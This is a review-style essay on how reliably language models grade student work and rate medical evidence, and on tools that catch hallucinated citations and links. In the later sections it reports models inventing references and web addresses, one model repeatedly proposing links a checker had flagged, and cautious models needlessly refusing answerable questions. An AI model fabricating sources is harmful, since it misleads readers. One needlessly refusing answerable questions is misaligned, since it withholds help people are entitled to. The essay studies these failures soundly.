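Where experts disagree a lot, a model's grades can easily fall within the range of theirs. In *BenGER* (2026), several reviewers marked answers to German law problems, and their marks for the same answer typically spanned 23.9 points. GPT-5.4-mini was off by 10.8 points on average from the reviewers' mean. It passed a stricter test of whether it could replace a reviewer when people had written the answers, but failed when other models had. By contrast, *Assessing the Reliability and Validity of Large Language Models for Automated Assessment* (2025) reports kappas between −0.04 and 0.02 for university essays, which is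 no better than chance.

### Bunched scores and harsh markers

All the open-weight models that Rangel and Davalos tested bunched their scores. Overall, 97% of the models' scores were 2, 3 or 4, compared with 85% of the human scores. Essays that people had scored 6 averaged 4.00 from the models, and essays that people had scored 1 averaged 2.15. The typical model gave a matching top score to only 3% of the essays that people had scored 5 or 6. The average error would not show this bunching. Kimi-K2.6's scores were only 0.01 points too low on average, because it marked weak essays up about as much as it marked strong ones down.

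Human markers also rewarded length more than the models did. The rank correlation between score and length was 0.73 for people and 0.42 for the median model. Rangel and Davalos used 100 human-scored essays to convert word counts into grades, and those grades reached a kappa of 0.688, higher than any of the open-weight models. Some of the models' disagreement with people may therefore come from human markers rewarding length, which isn't part of the marking scheme. But the models' scores still added information, since combining length with the average score of the three best models raised kappa to 0.758.

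Models can also differ greatly in severity while ranking essays about equally well. On the Portuguese essays, scored from 0 to 1,000, Llama 3.3 70B averaged 30 points above the human reference, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 189 below it. Their correlations with the human scores were 0.50 and 0.53. On the English essays, the gap between the harshest and most lenient model was 15–33% of the scale, while two trained people differed by about 1%.

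Severity matters most when there is a pass mark. With a pass mark of 600 on the Portuguese essays, 56% of all essays passed under the human scores but failed under Amazon's Nova Lite. Switching to a newer version of a model can also lower scores. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the essays 133 points lower than Sonnet 4.5 had, so a school that switched between two exams would see a large drop in scores even if its students wrote just as well.

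### Marking the same work twice

Schaus and Ronval had Gemini 3.8 Flash mark all 435 geometry scripts four times, and 49% of the students got the same total every time. The pass mark was 20 out of 40, and 23 students, whose average score was 19.88, passed in some runs and failed in others. AlGhamdi had Claude Opus 4.6 re-mark 15 exams a week later and found an intraclass correlation of 0.96, where 1 means the marks are identical.

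A model can grade consistently but inaccurately, though. Nine of Sunkavalli's 12 models met a common standard for consistency with a single marking, and the other three needed two. Even when averaged over three markings, the best model's scores were further from a human marker's than a second human's were on three of the four English essay sets. Averaging reduces random variation, but it doesn't correct a model's tendency to mark too harshly.

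Much of that random variation comes from sampling rather than from uncertainty that re-reading could resolve. AlGhamdi cites a test in which the agreement among Claude 3.7 Sonnet's grades over five markings was 0.985 at temperature zero and 0.750 at temperature one. In the same test, a model's consistency did not correlate with how well its grades agreed with people's.

### What the grade token reflects

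When a model writes a one-digit grade, the probability of each digit depends on how common that grade was in training as well as on the essay. If the essay doesn't clearly indicate a grade, the model lowers its expected training loss by giving common grades more probability. In Rangel and Davalos' sample, people gave 372 essays a 3 and only 10 a 6. A model that had learned these frequencies would give a 6 more probability than a 3 only if the essay's features were more than 37 times as likely in essays graded 6 as in essays graded 3.

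This would produce bunching even in a model that can tell good writing from bad. The models in the study saw only the marking scheme and the essay, so any such expectation must have come from their training. The study doesn't measure how strong it was. Rangel and Davalos suggest that another cause is the marking scheme, which gives the least guidance about very good and very bad essays.

*TrustJudge* (2025) points out that taking only the most probable grade throws away information. Suppose a model gives one essay a 60% chance of a 3 and a 40% chance of a 4, and another essay a 60% chance of a 3 and a 40% chance of a 2. Both get a 3, but averaging the grades, weighted by their probabilities, gives the first essay 3.4 and the second 2.6.

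*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) found that this weighted average consistently did better than the most probable score when models judged answers. The average helped less when the model reasoned before scoring, because the reasoning left nearly all the probability on one score. Removing the reasoning often improved the judgements. A weighted average can break ties, but it doesn't by itself stop scores from bunching, because it also stays near the middle when the model is unsure.

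### Detailed marking schemes

Detailed criteria often bring a model's marks closer to an expert's, though sometimes only on average. AlGhamdi describes a study in which ChatGPT-4 marked 60 short answers by medical students on a five-point scale. Its marks were about 0.4 points too high on average when it had no question-specific marking scheme. Adding one removed the average difference, but its marks still often differed from the human marker's by a point or more on individual answers.

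*LLMs as Teaching Assistants for Mathematics Exam Grading* (2026) found that telling models to give partial credit more freely brought their marks substantially closer to the human ones. But Gemini 3.1 Pro Extended, without that instruction, had the highest correlation with the human totals. The instruction seems to have done more to correct harsh marking than to improve the ranking of students. Rangel and Davalos also cite earlier work in which longer marking schemes often failed to improve essay scoring.

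Schaus and Ronval went further and had ordinary software calculate the grade. For an eight-point trigonometry question, Gemini answered yes or no to five criteria, such as whether the student had found both square roots, and the software added up the points. The total can reach either end of the scale without the model having to choose a rare grade. This may be why Gemini's scores were as spread out as the graders', but the researchers didn't compare the method with asking Gemini for a single mark.

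### Does the justification match the score?

A model can describe a mistake correctly and still give the wrong mark. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) includes two cases in which a model named the student's key error but gave more marks than the expert did. The paper attributes this mainly to how the model turned errors into marks, not to a failure to find them. In the Thai bar exam, Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.4 Pro all named the missing section of law, which was the strict examiner's reason for giving 1 mark. But all three gave marks well above that examiner's and below those of the other two examiners.

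The order of the fields may also matter. Rangel and Davalos' schema put the score before the reason, so the reason could not influence the score unless the model had already reasoned in private. *Teach-to-Reason with Scoring* (2025) deliberately trains a model to write the score first. Schaus and Ronval's schema put the justification first, so that the yes-or-no decisions could draw on it.

They also checked whether Gemini's feedback was about the right student. Given a script and five pieces of feedback, a second run of the model picked the one written for that script 90% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. This is good evidence that the feedback describes the script, but it doesn't test whether the feedback explains the mark.

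A better test is to change the work and see whether the explanation changes with the score. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) did this with medical questions instead of student work. In one question, the patient's mental state on arrival was rarely mentioned in GPT-4o's explanations, yet removing it had one of the largest effects on the model's answers. *From Scoring to Explanations* (2026) similarly tests scores for teaching quality by deleting the sentences that a model ranks as important. It notes that nobody had systematically compared such explanations with established ways of measuring what influences a score.

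Researchers could also change the score itself, for example by replacing a 3 with a 5 before the model writes its reason. If the model then defended the 5 as fluently as it had defended the 3, its reason would not be evidence for either score. Neither Rangel and Davalos nor Schaus and Ronval tried this.

Feedback can also be less detailed than it looks. In a software engineering course, *Beyond Score Accuracy* (2026) found that a model's separate scores for different qualities mostly reflected one overall impression. The model's feedback identified misconceptions far less often than the instructors' feedback did, and it had the same positive tone for good and bad answers. People also let an overall impression influence their separate scores, and Sunkavalli found no clear evidence that models do this more than people. Asking for each score in a separate request roughly halved the effect.

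### Ratings of medical evidence

Medical reviewers don't always agree when they use GRADE, a system for rating certainty about a treatment's effect as high, moderate, low or very low. In *Evidence Mapping, Certainty Appraisal, and Acupoint Prescription Pattern Mining of Acupuncture*, two reviewers gave the same rating to 68.5% of 162 outcomes, but their kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.456. Nearly all of the final ratings were low or very low, so the reviewers would often have agreed by chance. In another review, *Concerns of Using Large Language Models in Health Care Research and Practice*, kappa for GRADE ratings ranged from 0.5 to 1.0 between different pairs of reviewers.

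Automated GRADE ratings so far rely mainly on fixed rules. *Toward automating GRADE classification* (2025) tested one such program on 115 reviews, and the program matched the human rating 63.2% of the time, with a kappa of 0.44. The group responsible for GRADE is building an official tool that also starts from decision rules, and it plans to add generative AI later. Sousa-Pinto, Marques-Cruz and colleagues (2026) describe the tool in *AI-enabled GRADE*.

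Researchers have tested language models more often on risk of bias, a judgement of how far a trial's design could have distorted its result. This judgement feeds into a GRADE rating. The results conflict. *Large language models for risk-of-bias assessment in randomised clinical trials* reports kappas of 0.06–0.13 for four models using RoB 2, the current assessment tool, and 0.27–0.39 using the older one. But *Retrieve-Then-Verify for Evaluating Evidence Support and Hallucination* reports a quadratic weighted kappa of 0.81 between GPT-5 and human ratings, compared with about 0.5 for two older models.

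GPT-5 is newer than the four models in the first study, but the choice of human reference may also explain part of the difference. *Evaluating large language model performance in Risk of Bias assessments* compared ChatGPT-o3, an expert panel and the original review authors. The median kappa was 0.33 between the model and the panel, 0.14 between the model and the review authors, and 0.28 between the panel and the review authors. The two human groups agreed so little with each other that a model could hardly agree well with both.

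Agreement can be much higher when the rating consists of yes-or-no questions. Marques-Cruz, Pinto and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5, a much older model, to assess the quality of systematic reviews with such a checklist, and it reached a kappa of 0.90 with human ratings. When it assessed the same reviews 60 times, its answers varied for 11% of them. In *Assessing methodologic quality of SRs with LLMs* (Yao et al., 2025), step-by-step instructions also raised GPT's agreement with people on the most important criteria, from 77% to 91%.

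## Which remedies work, and on which errors?

The most effective remedy for wrong citation fields is to have software, not the model, copy them from a database. In one test, this raised the share of perfect references from 47% to 83%, and most of the remaining errors occurred because the software copied the record of the wrong paper. Checking a finished reference list can catch most false references, but most checkers also flag many real ones. A recent method for deciding when a model should decline to answer reduced needless refusals more than it reduced unsupported answers.

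### Revising an entry against a record

Rao and Callison-Burch, who found that models with web search got only 50.9% of entries fully correct, wrote a small program called clibib to correct them. It contains no language model. It passes an identifier, such as a DOI, to the Zotero Translation Server, which collects publication records from publishers' pages and databases. In the main experiment, the correction had five steps:

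1. The model writes an entry with the help of web search.
2. Separate software gives clibib the paper's web address, or its DOI or title if there is no address.
3. clibib returns the matching record. If the Zotero server finds nothing, clibib searches CrossRef, a registry of DOIs.
4. The software compares the title of the record with the title of the paper. It divides the number of words they share by the number of different words in both, and rejects the record if the result is below 0.3.
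5. The model receives its own entry and the record, without access to search. Its instructions are to use the record's value for every field, and to keep its own value only where the record has none.

This raised the share of correct fields from 83.6% to 91.5% and the share of fully correct entries to 78.3%. It also made 0.8% of the previously correct fields wrong, about one for every 13 it fixed.

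Rao and Callison-Burch also had the model search the web, call clibib and write the entry in one process. This fixed 1,277 fields but broke 592, or 4.8% of those that had been correct. The table shows the percentage of correct fields. Google's software didn't allow the combined version.

| Model | Web search only | Search and lookup combined | Separate revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 81.4 | 86.7 | 92.5 |
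| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 80.4 | 84.0 | 87.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 88.9 | not tested | 94.9 |

The researchers conclude that comparing two entries is easier than searching and revising at once. But the separate revision also used web addresses and DOIs from the benchmark's own data, while in the combined version the model had to find the right paper itself. This difference probably explains much of the improvement on fields taken from a different paper, of which GPT-5 corrected 15% in the combined version and 57% in the separate one. Someone who has only a vague description of a paper would probably see smaller gains.

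The combined version corrected 49% of missing fields and 48% of partly correct ones, but only 18% of invented fields and 15% of fields from another paper. A lookup can't help if the model looks up the wrong paper or if no database has the right one. Overall, 11% of lookups found nothing, rising to 18% for AI papers, many of which are workshop papers or preprints.

The benchmark's correct answers came partly from the same Zotero server, which could have inflated the gains. Rao and Callison-Burch therefore repeated the comparison in the three fields where they had also consulted other databases, and the gain was 9.8 percentage points instead of 8.0. This is only partly reassuring, because the other databases contained about half of the papers in those fields.

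### Why searching the web leaves errors

The models searched the web for 97.4% of entries, and 84.2% of the fields in those entries were correct. Consulting more sources doesn't seem to improve accuracy. GPT-5 consulted a median of 50 sources per entry and Gemini only eight, yet Gemini was more accurate. GPT-5 didn't search for 49 entries, nearly all for famous papers, and got 85.1% of the fields in those entries right from memory.

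Even after finding the right page, a model has to write out every field one token at a time. It can leave a field out or replace the value on the page with a more familiar one.

### Keeping the model out of the data

In *Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations*, Szeider (2026) tested the writing step separately. Szeider's software connects a model to DBLP, a database of more than six million computer science publications. The model interprets an informal reference such as "Devlin paper from 2018", searches DBLP, and chooses a record. It then passes on only the record's identifier and a short label for the citation. The software fetches the entry from DBLP, inserts the label, and writes the entry straight to a file, so the authors, title and pages never pass through the model. If the model gets the identifier wrong, the fetch will usually fail and the model will receive an error message,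 whereas a wrong page number in an entry the model wrote itself would not trigger an error.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to find 104 papers from vague descriptions, such as "Grassi's paper on computer virus from 2025". The table shows the percentage of references with each outcome, averaged over three runs.

| Outcome | Web search | DBLP search, model writes the entry | DBLP search, software writes the entry |
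|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 28.2 | 47.1 | 82.7 |
| Right paper, missing fields or authors | 16.4 | 36.5 | 0 |
| Right paper, wrong values | 6.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong paper | 18.6 | 15.1 | 15.7 |
| Not found | 30.1 | 1.3 | 1.6 |

With web search alone, the model sometimes replaced an unfamiliar name with a more common one, changing "Ma'mon Abu Hammad" to "Manal Abu Hammad". When it could copy from DBLP's search results, it stopped making such errors but often left out the DOI, volume or pages. The search results may not have included volumes and pages, since Szeider lists DOIs among the data that DBLP returns but not those two.

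The zeros in the last column are guaranteed because DBLP supplied both the entries and the correct answers. The 15.7% rate of references to the wrong paper is more informative, and it hardly depends on where the entry comes from. Many of the descriptions fit several papers, and the model couldn't ask which one the user meant. In normal use, it could show the candidates and let the user choose.

Databases can also be wrong. Xu and colleagues found the same incorrect title for *AugMix*, a 2020 paper on image recognition, in 16 conference papers. They traced it to the "cite" button on OpenReview, the website that hosts the paper, so software that copied this record would have repeated the error.

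### Figures that software recalculates

The same approach works for numbers. The 2017 basketball study showed this with a simple template that copied each statistic from a fixed cell. *FinGround* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) applies the idea to a model's answers about company filings, but uses software to check the figures after the model has written them.

FinGround splits an answer into individual claims and sorts them into six types. For a plain figure, it looks for a table cell with the same value, unit, period and company. For a calculated figure, it chooses one of 47 standard formulas, takes the inputs from table cells, and repeats the calculation. If a company has revenue of $500 million and cost of goods sold of $209.5 million, its gross margin is 58.1%. FinGround would reject a claim of 62.4% but accept 58.3%, because it allows a difference of 0.5% for rounding.

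Calculated figures were the most error-prone type of claim in the test, with 28.4% of them wrong or unsupported. FinGround, a specialised checker, checked these claims more accurately than SelfCheckGPT, a general checker that looks for inconsistencies between a model's answers. FinGround scored 90.2 and SelfCheckGPT scored 71.3 on a scale that combines missed errors and false alarms, where 100 is perfect.

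FinGround found 90.2% of hallucinated claims across all types, and 92.7% of the claims it flagged were hallucinated. It was weaker on near misses, finding only 71.4% of wrong values within 5% of the true one. Models often get the leading digits of a figure right and the last ones wrong, so near misses may be common in practice.

FinGround then rewrites the claims it has flagged and adds a reference to the table, row and column. In a four-week trial, 24 financial analysts could check a figure in seconds using these references, which they strongly preferred to paragraph references. But when the software didn't keep rows and columns together as it divided up a document, 23% of the cell references pointed to the wrong place. Even an accurate reference only shows where a number came from, so a model can still cite a real cell from the wrong year, as Qwen3.5-9B did with Bank of America's derivatives.

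FinGround reduces unsupported claims much more than it increases correct answers. On FinQA, a set of questions about company reports, 18.6% of GPT-4o's claims were hallucinated, compared with 3.6% of FinGround's. Part of this difference came from finding better source passages, since GPT-4o's rate fell to 11.3% when given the same passages. With those passages, GPT-4o answered 75.8% of questions correctly and FinGround answered 75.1%.

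Rewriting also introduced new errors in 4.1% of a sample of 300 rewritten claims. Deleting flagged claims avoids this, but it lowered the share of correct answers on FinQA from 75.1% to 70.2%. Across 1,847 questions, the analysts reported 27 hallucinations that the system had missed, more than half of which involved calculations. The analysts may have missed others.

### Asking a model about its own references

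Asking a model further questions about a reference can sometimes reveal that the model invented it. Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues (2024) checked references this way, without a database, in *Do Language Models Know When They’re Hallucinating References?* A direct question asks whether the paper exists, while an indirect one asks, for example, who wrote it. When asked repeatedly who wrote a paper, models including GPT-4 often gave different names each time if the paper was invented, but often named the right authors if it was real. According to Szeider, the indirect questions led to a 20–30% reduction in the share of accepted references that were invented.

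This works only if the model's guesses vary. GPT-4.1, which dated several older papers to 2023, might well give the same wrong year again. The method is therefore better suited to finding invented papers than wrong fields in real ones.

### False alarms from citation checkers

Newer checkers compare references with databases, ask a language model to judge them, or do both. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested these checkers on 2,526 references, of which 1,036 were real. Most of the others were real references that the researchers had altered, for example by swapping two papers' authors or changing a word in the title.

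The usefulness of a checker depends heavily on how rare false references are. If a share $\pi$ of references is false, and a checker flags a share $d$ of the false ones and a share $f$ of the real ones, then

$$\text{share of flags that are right}=\frac{\pi d}{\pi d+(1-\pi)f}$$

Kim and colleagues consider 2% a realistic value for $\pi$ in conference papers. The table applies their results to 1,000 references, of which 20 are false.

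| Checker | False references caught (of 20) | Real references flagged (of 980) | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| DOI lookup only | 4 | 42 | 9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10 | 49 | 16% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18 | 158 | 10% |
| GPT-5.1 | 17 | 403 | 4% |
| GPT-5.1 with database lookups | 19 | 468 | 4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 18 | 688 | 3% |
| bibtex-updater | 16 | 50 | 25% |
| bibtex-updater, then Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 20 | 36 | 35% |

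Claude Sonnet 4.6 catches 18 of the 20 false references, but nine out of ten of its flags are wrong. Zhao, Wang and colleagues estimate that 0.39% of references on arXiv are invented. If false references were that rare, only 2% of the model's flags would be right.

Database access made GPT-5.1 catch more false references but also flag more real ones. Each database lacks many real papers, and the model tended to treat one failed lookup as proof that the reference was invented. The combination in the last row avoids this by having bibtex-updater, a rule-based program, handle the clear cases and pass only the uncertain ones to Claude. However, Kim and colleagues developed bibtex-updater alongside the benchmark, and they describe its results as an upper limit on what to expect elsewhere.

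The false-alarm rates are also unstable. Rewording the prompt changed a model's rate by 10 to 37 percentage points. GPT-5.1's rate rose from 41% to 76% on papers from 2024 and 2025, many of which were probably too new for it to know. Models most often missed swapped authors and titles that differed from the real one by a word or two.

The ranking also depends on what counts as a hallucination. If flagging a real paper with a wrong venue counts as a false accusation, bibtex-updater alone does better than the combination. Conferences have not agreed on a definition, though some already reject papers over hallucinated references.

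In *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, Badalova and Mayr (2026) tried five available tools on three documents whose 104 references they had checked by hand.

| Tool | Problem references caught (of 33) | Real references flagged (of 71) |
|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 |

Every tool flagged more than a quarter of the real references, and HalRef flagged three-quarters. One reason is that most of the tools have to extract references from a PDF, and an extraction error can make a real reference impossible to find. The test is small, and 26 of the 33 problem references came from one document.

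HalluCiteChecker had the fewest false alarms but missed almost half of the problems. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) designed it to run offline on an ordinary laptop in seconds. It uses local copies of three databases that mainly cover computer science and related fields, so it may do worse on papers from other disciplines.

A high detection rate means little without a false-alarm rate, the share of real references that a checker wrongly flags. *Hallucination Detector* (2026) reports that a checker from AtomGPT flagged 94 of 100 known fake references from papers accepted at NeurIPS, a large AI conference. The test included no real references, so a program that flagged every reference would have caught all 100.

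Checking web links is easier, because a program can try to open them. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* describes urlhealth, a tool that tests each link and, if the page is missing, looks for an old copy in the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine. A copy shows that the page once existed, while the lack of one means the model probably invented the address. When models could use the tool to correct their answers, the share of dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

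A smaller model, GPT-5-nano, also called the tool but kept proposing links that the tool had flagged, and 7.5% of its final links were dead. For the other three models, the tool could not classify 10–20% of links, often because a website blocked automated visits. Most of these links probably work, since 89% of a sample of 600 led to live or blocked pages. A working link doesn't show that the page supports the claim.

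### Deciding when to abstain

Databases and checkers can't help much when the right response is that there is no answer. Some models do better when they are given a way to leave a field blank or told that errors lose points, but neither remedy is reliable. Nguyen and colleagues, who identified the Commit-Abstain Circuit, left the language model unchanged and trained a small separate network to read the outputs of the circuit's parts and decide whether the model should answer.

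This network made the right decision 81.4% of the time, 12.2 percentage points more often than the models did by default. Most of the gain came from answering more of the answerable questions.

| Decision | Model's default | With the added network |
|---|---|---|
| Declines an answerable question | 32.0% | 12.7% |
| Answers an unanswerable question | 29.6% | about 25% |

The last figure is calculated from the other results, which imply that half of the test questions were answerable. In 1,000 such questions, the network would prevent about 97 needless refusals but only about 25 unsupported answers. A developer could make the network more cautious by raising the probability at which it allows an answer, but it would then also refuse more answerable questions.

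The method also raised accuracy by an average of 6.9 points on two sets of questions that the network had not trained on. It needs access to the model's internal workings, so users of commercial chatbots can't add it themselves. The study covers only questions that have no answer or lack the necessary information, so it doesn't test whether the network would stop a model from giving a wrong page number for a real article.

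Refusals are also the main drawback of cautious commercial models. Gemini 4 Carbon, for example, may have declined to answer about half the questions on AA-Omniscience. A lower rate of wrong answers is a clear improvement only if the model doesn't also give fewer right ones.

### What researchers say they check

In a 2026 survey that drew 94 valid responses from researchers, Xu and colleagues asked AI users whether they verify a reference that looks perfect when it comes from an AI tool. Of the 75 who answered, 86.7% said they always do. But 41.5% of all respondents admitted to copying reference entries from the internet without checking them, and 17.3% of AI users had cited a paper that AI suggested without reading it in full.

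Xu and colleagues suspect that respondents overstated how careful they are. That is plausible, but the answers don't contradict each other. Someone can check every reference from a chatbot and still trust an entry from Google Scholar, whose "cite" button is the main source of reference details for 72.6% of those who answered that question. The survey also relies entirely on self-reports. The *AugMix* error is more direct evidence, because 16 papers used a wrong title that a look at *AugMix* itself would have corrected.

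Reviewers don't make up for this. Of the 30 who answered, seven said they check the reference list carefully and 18 said they skim it. Four-fifths had never suspected a submission of containing fake references, although 41% of AI users said they often or very often get non-existent papers when they ask a chatbot for references. When respondents find a suspicious reference in a published paper, 44.4% ignore it or check it without reporting it.

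Among respondents, 91.5% hold authors responsible for the accuracy of citations, and 70.2% strongly support automatic checks when authors submit a paper. Someone would still have to review the references these checks flag. Xu and colleagues needed 16 people and about a month to review the 2,530 references their software had flagged.
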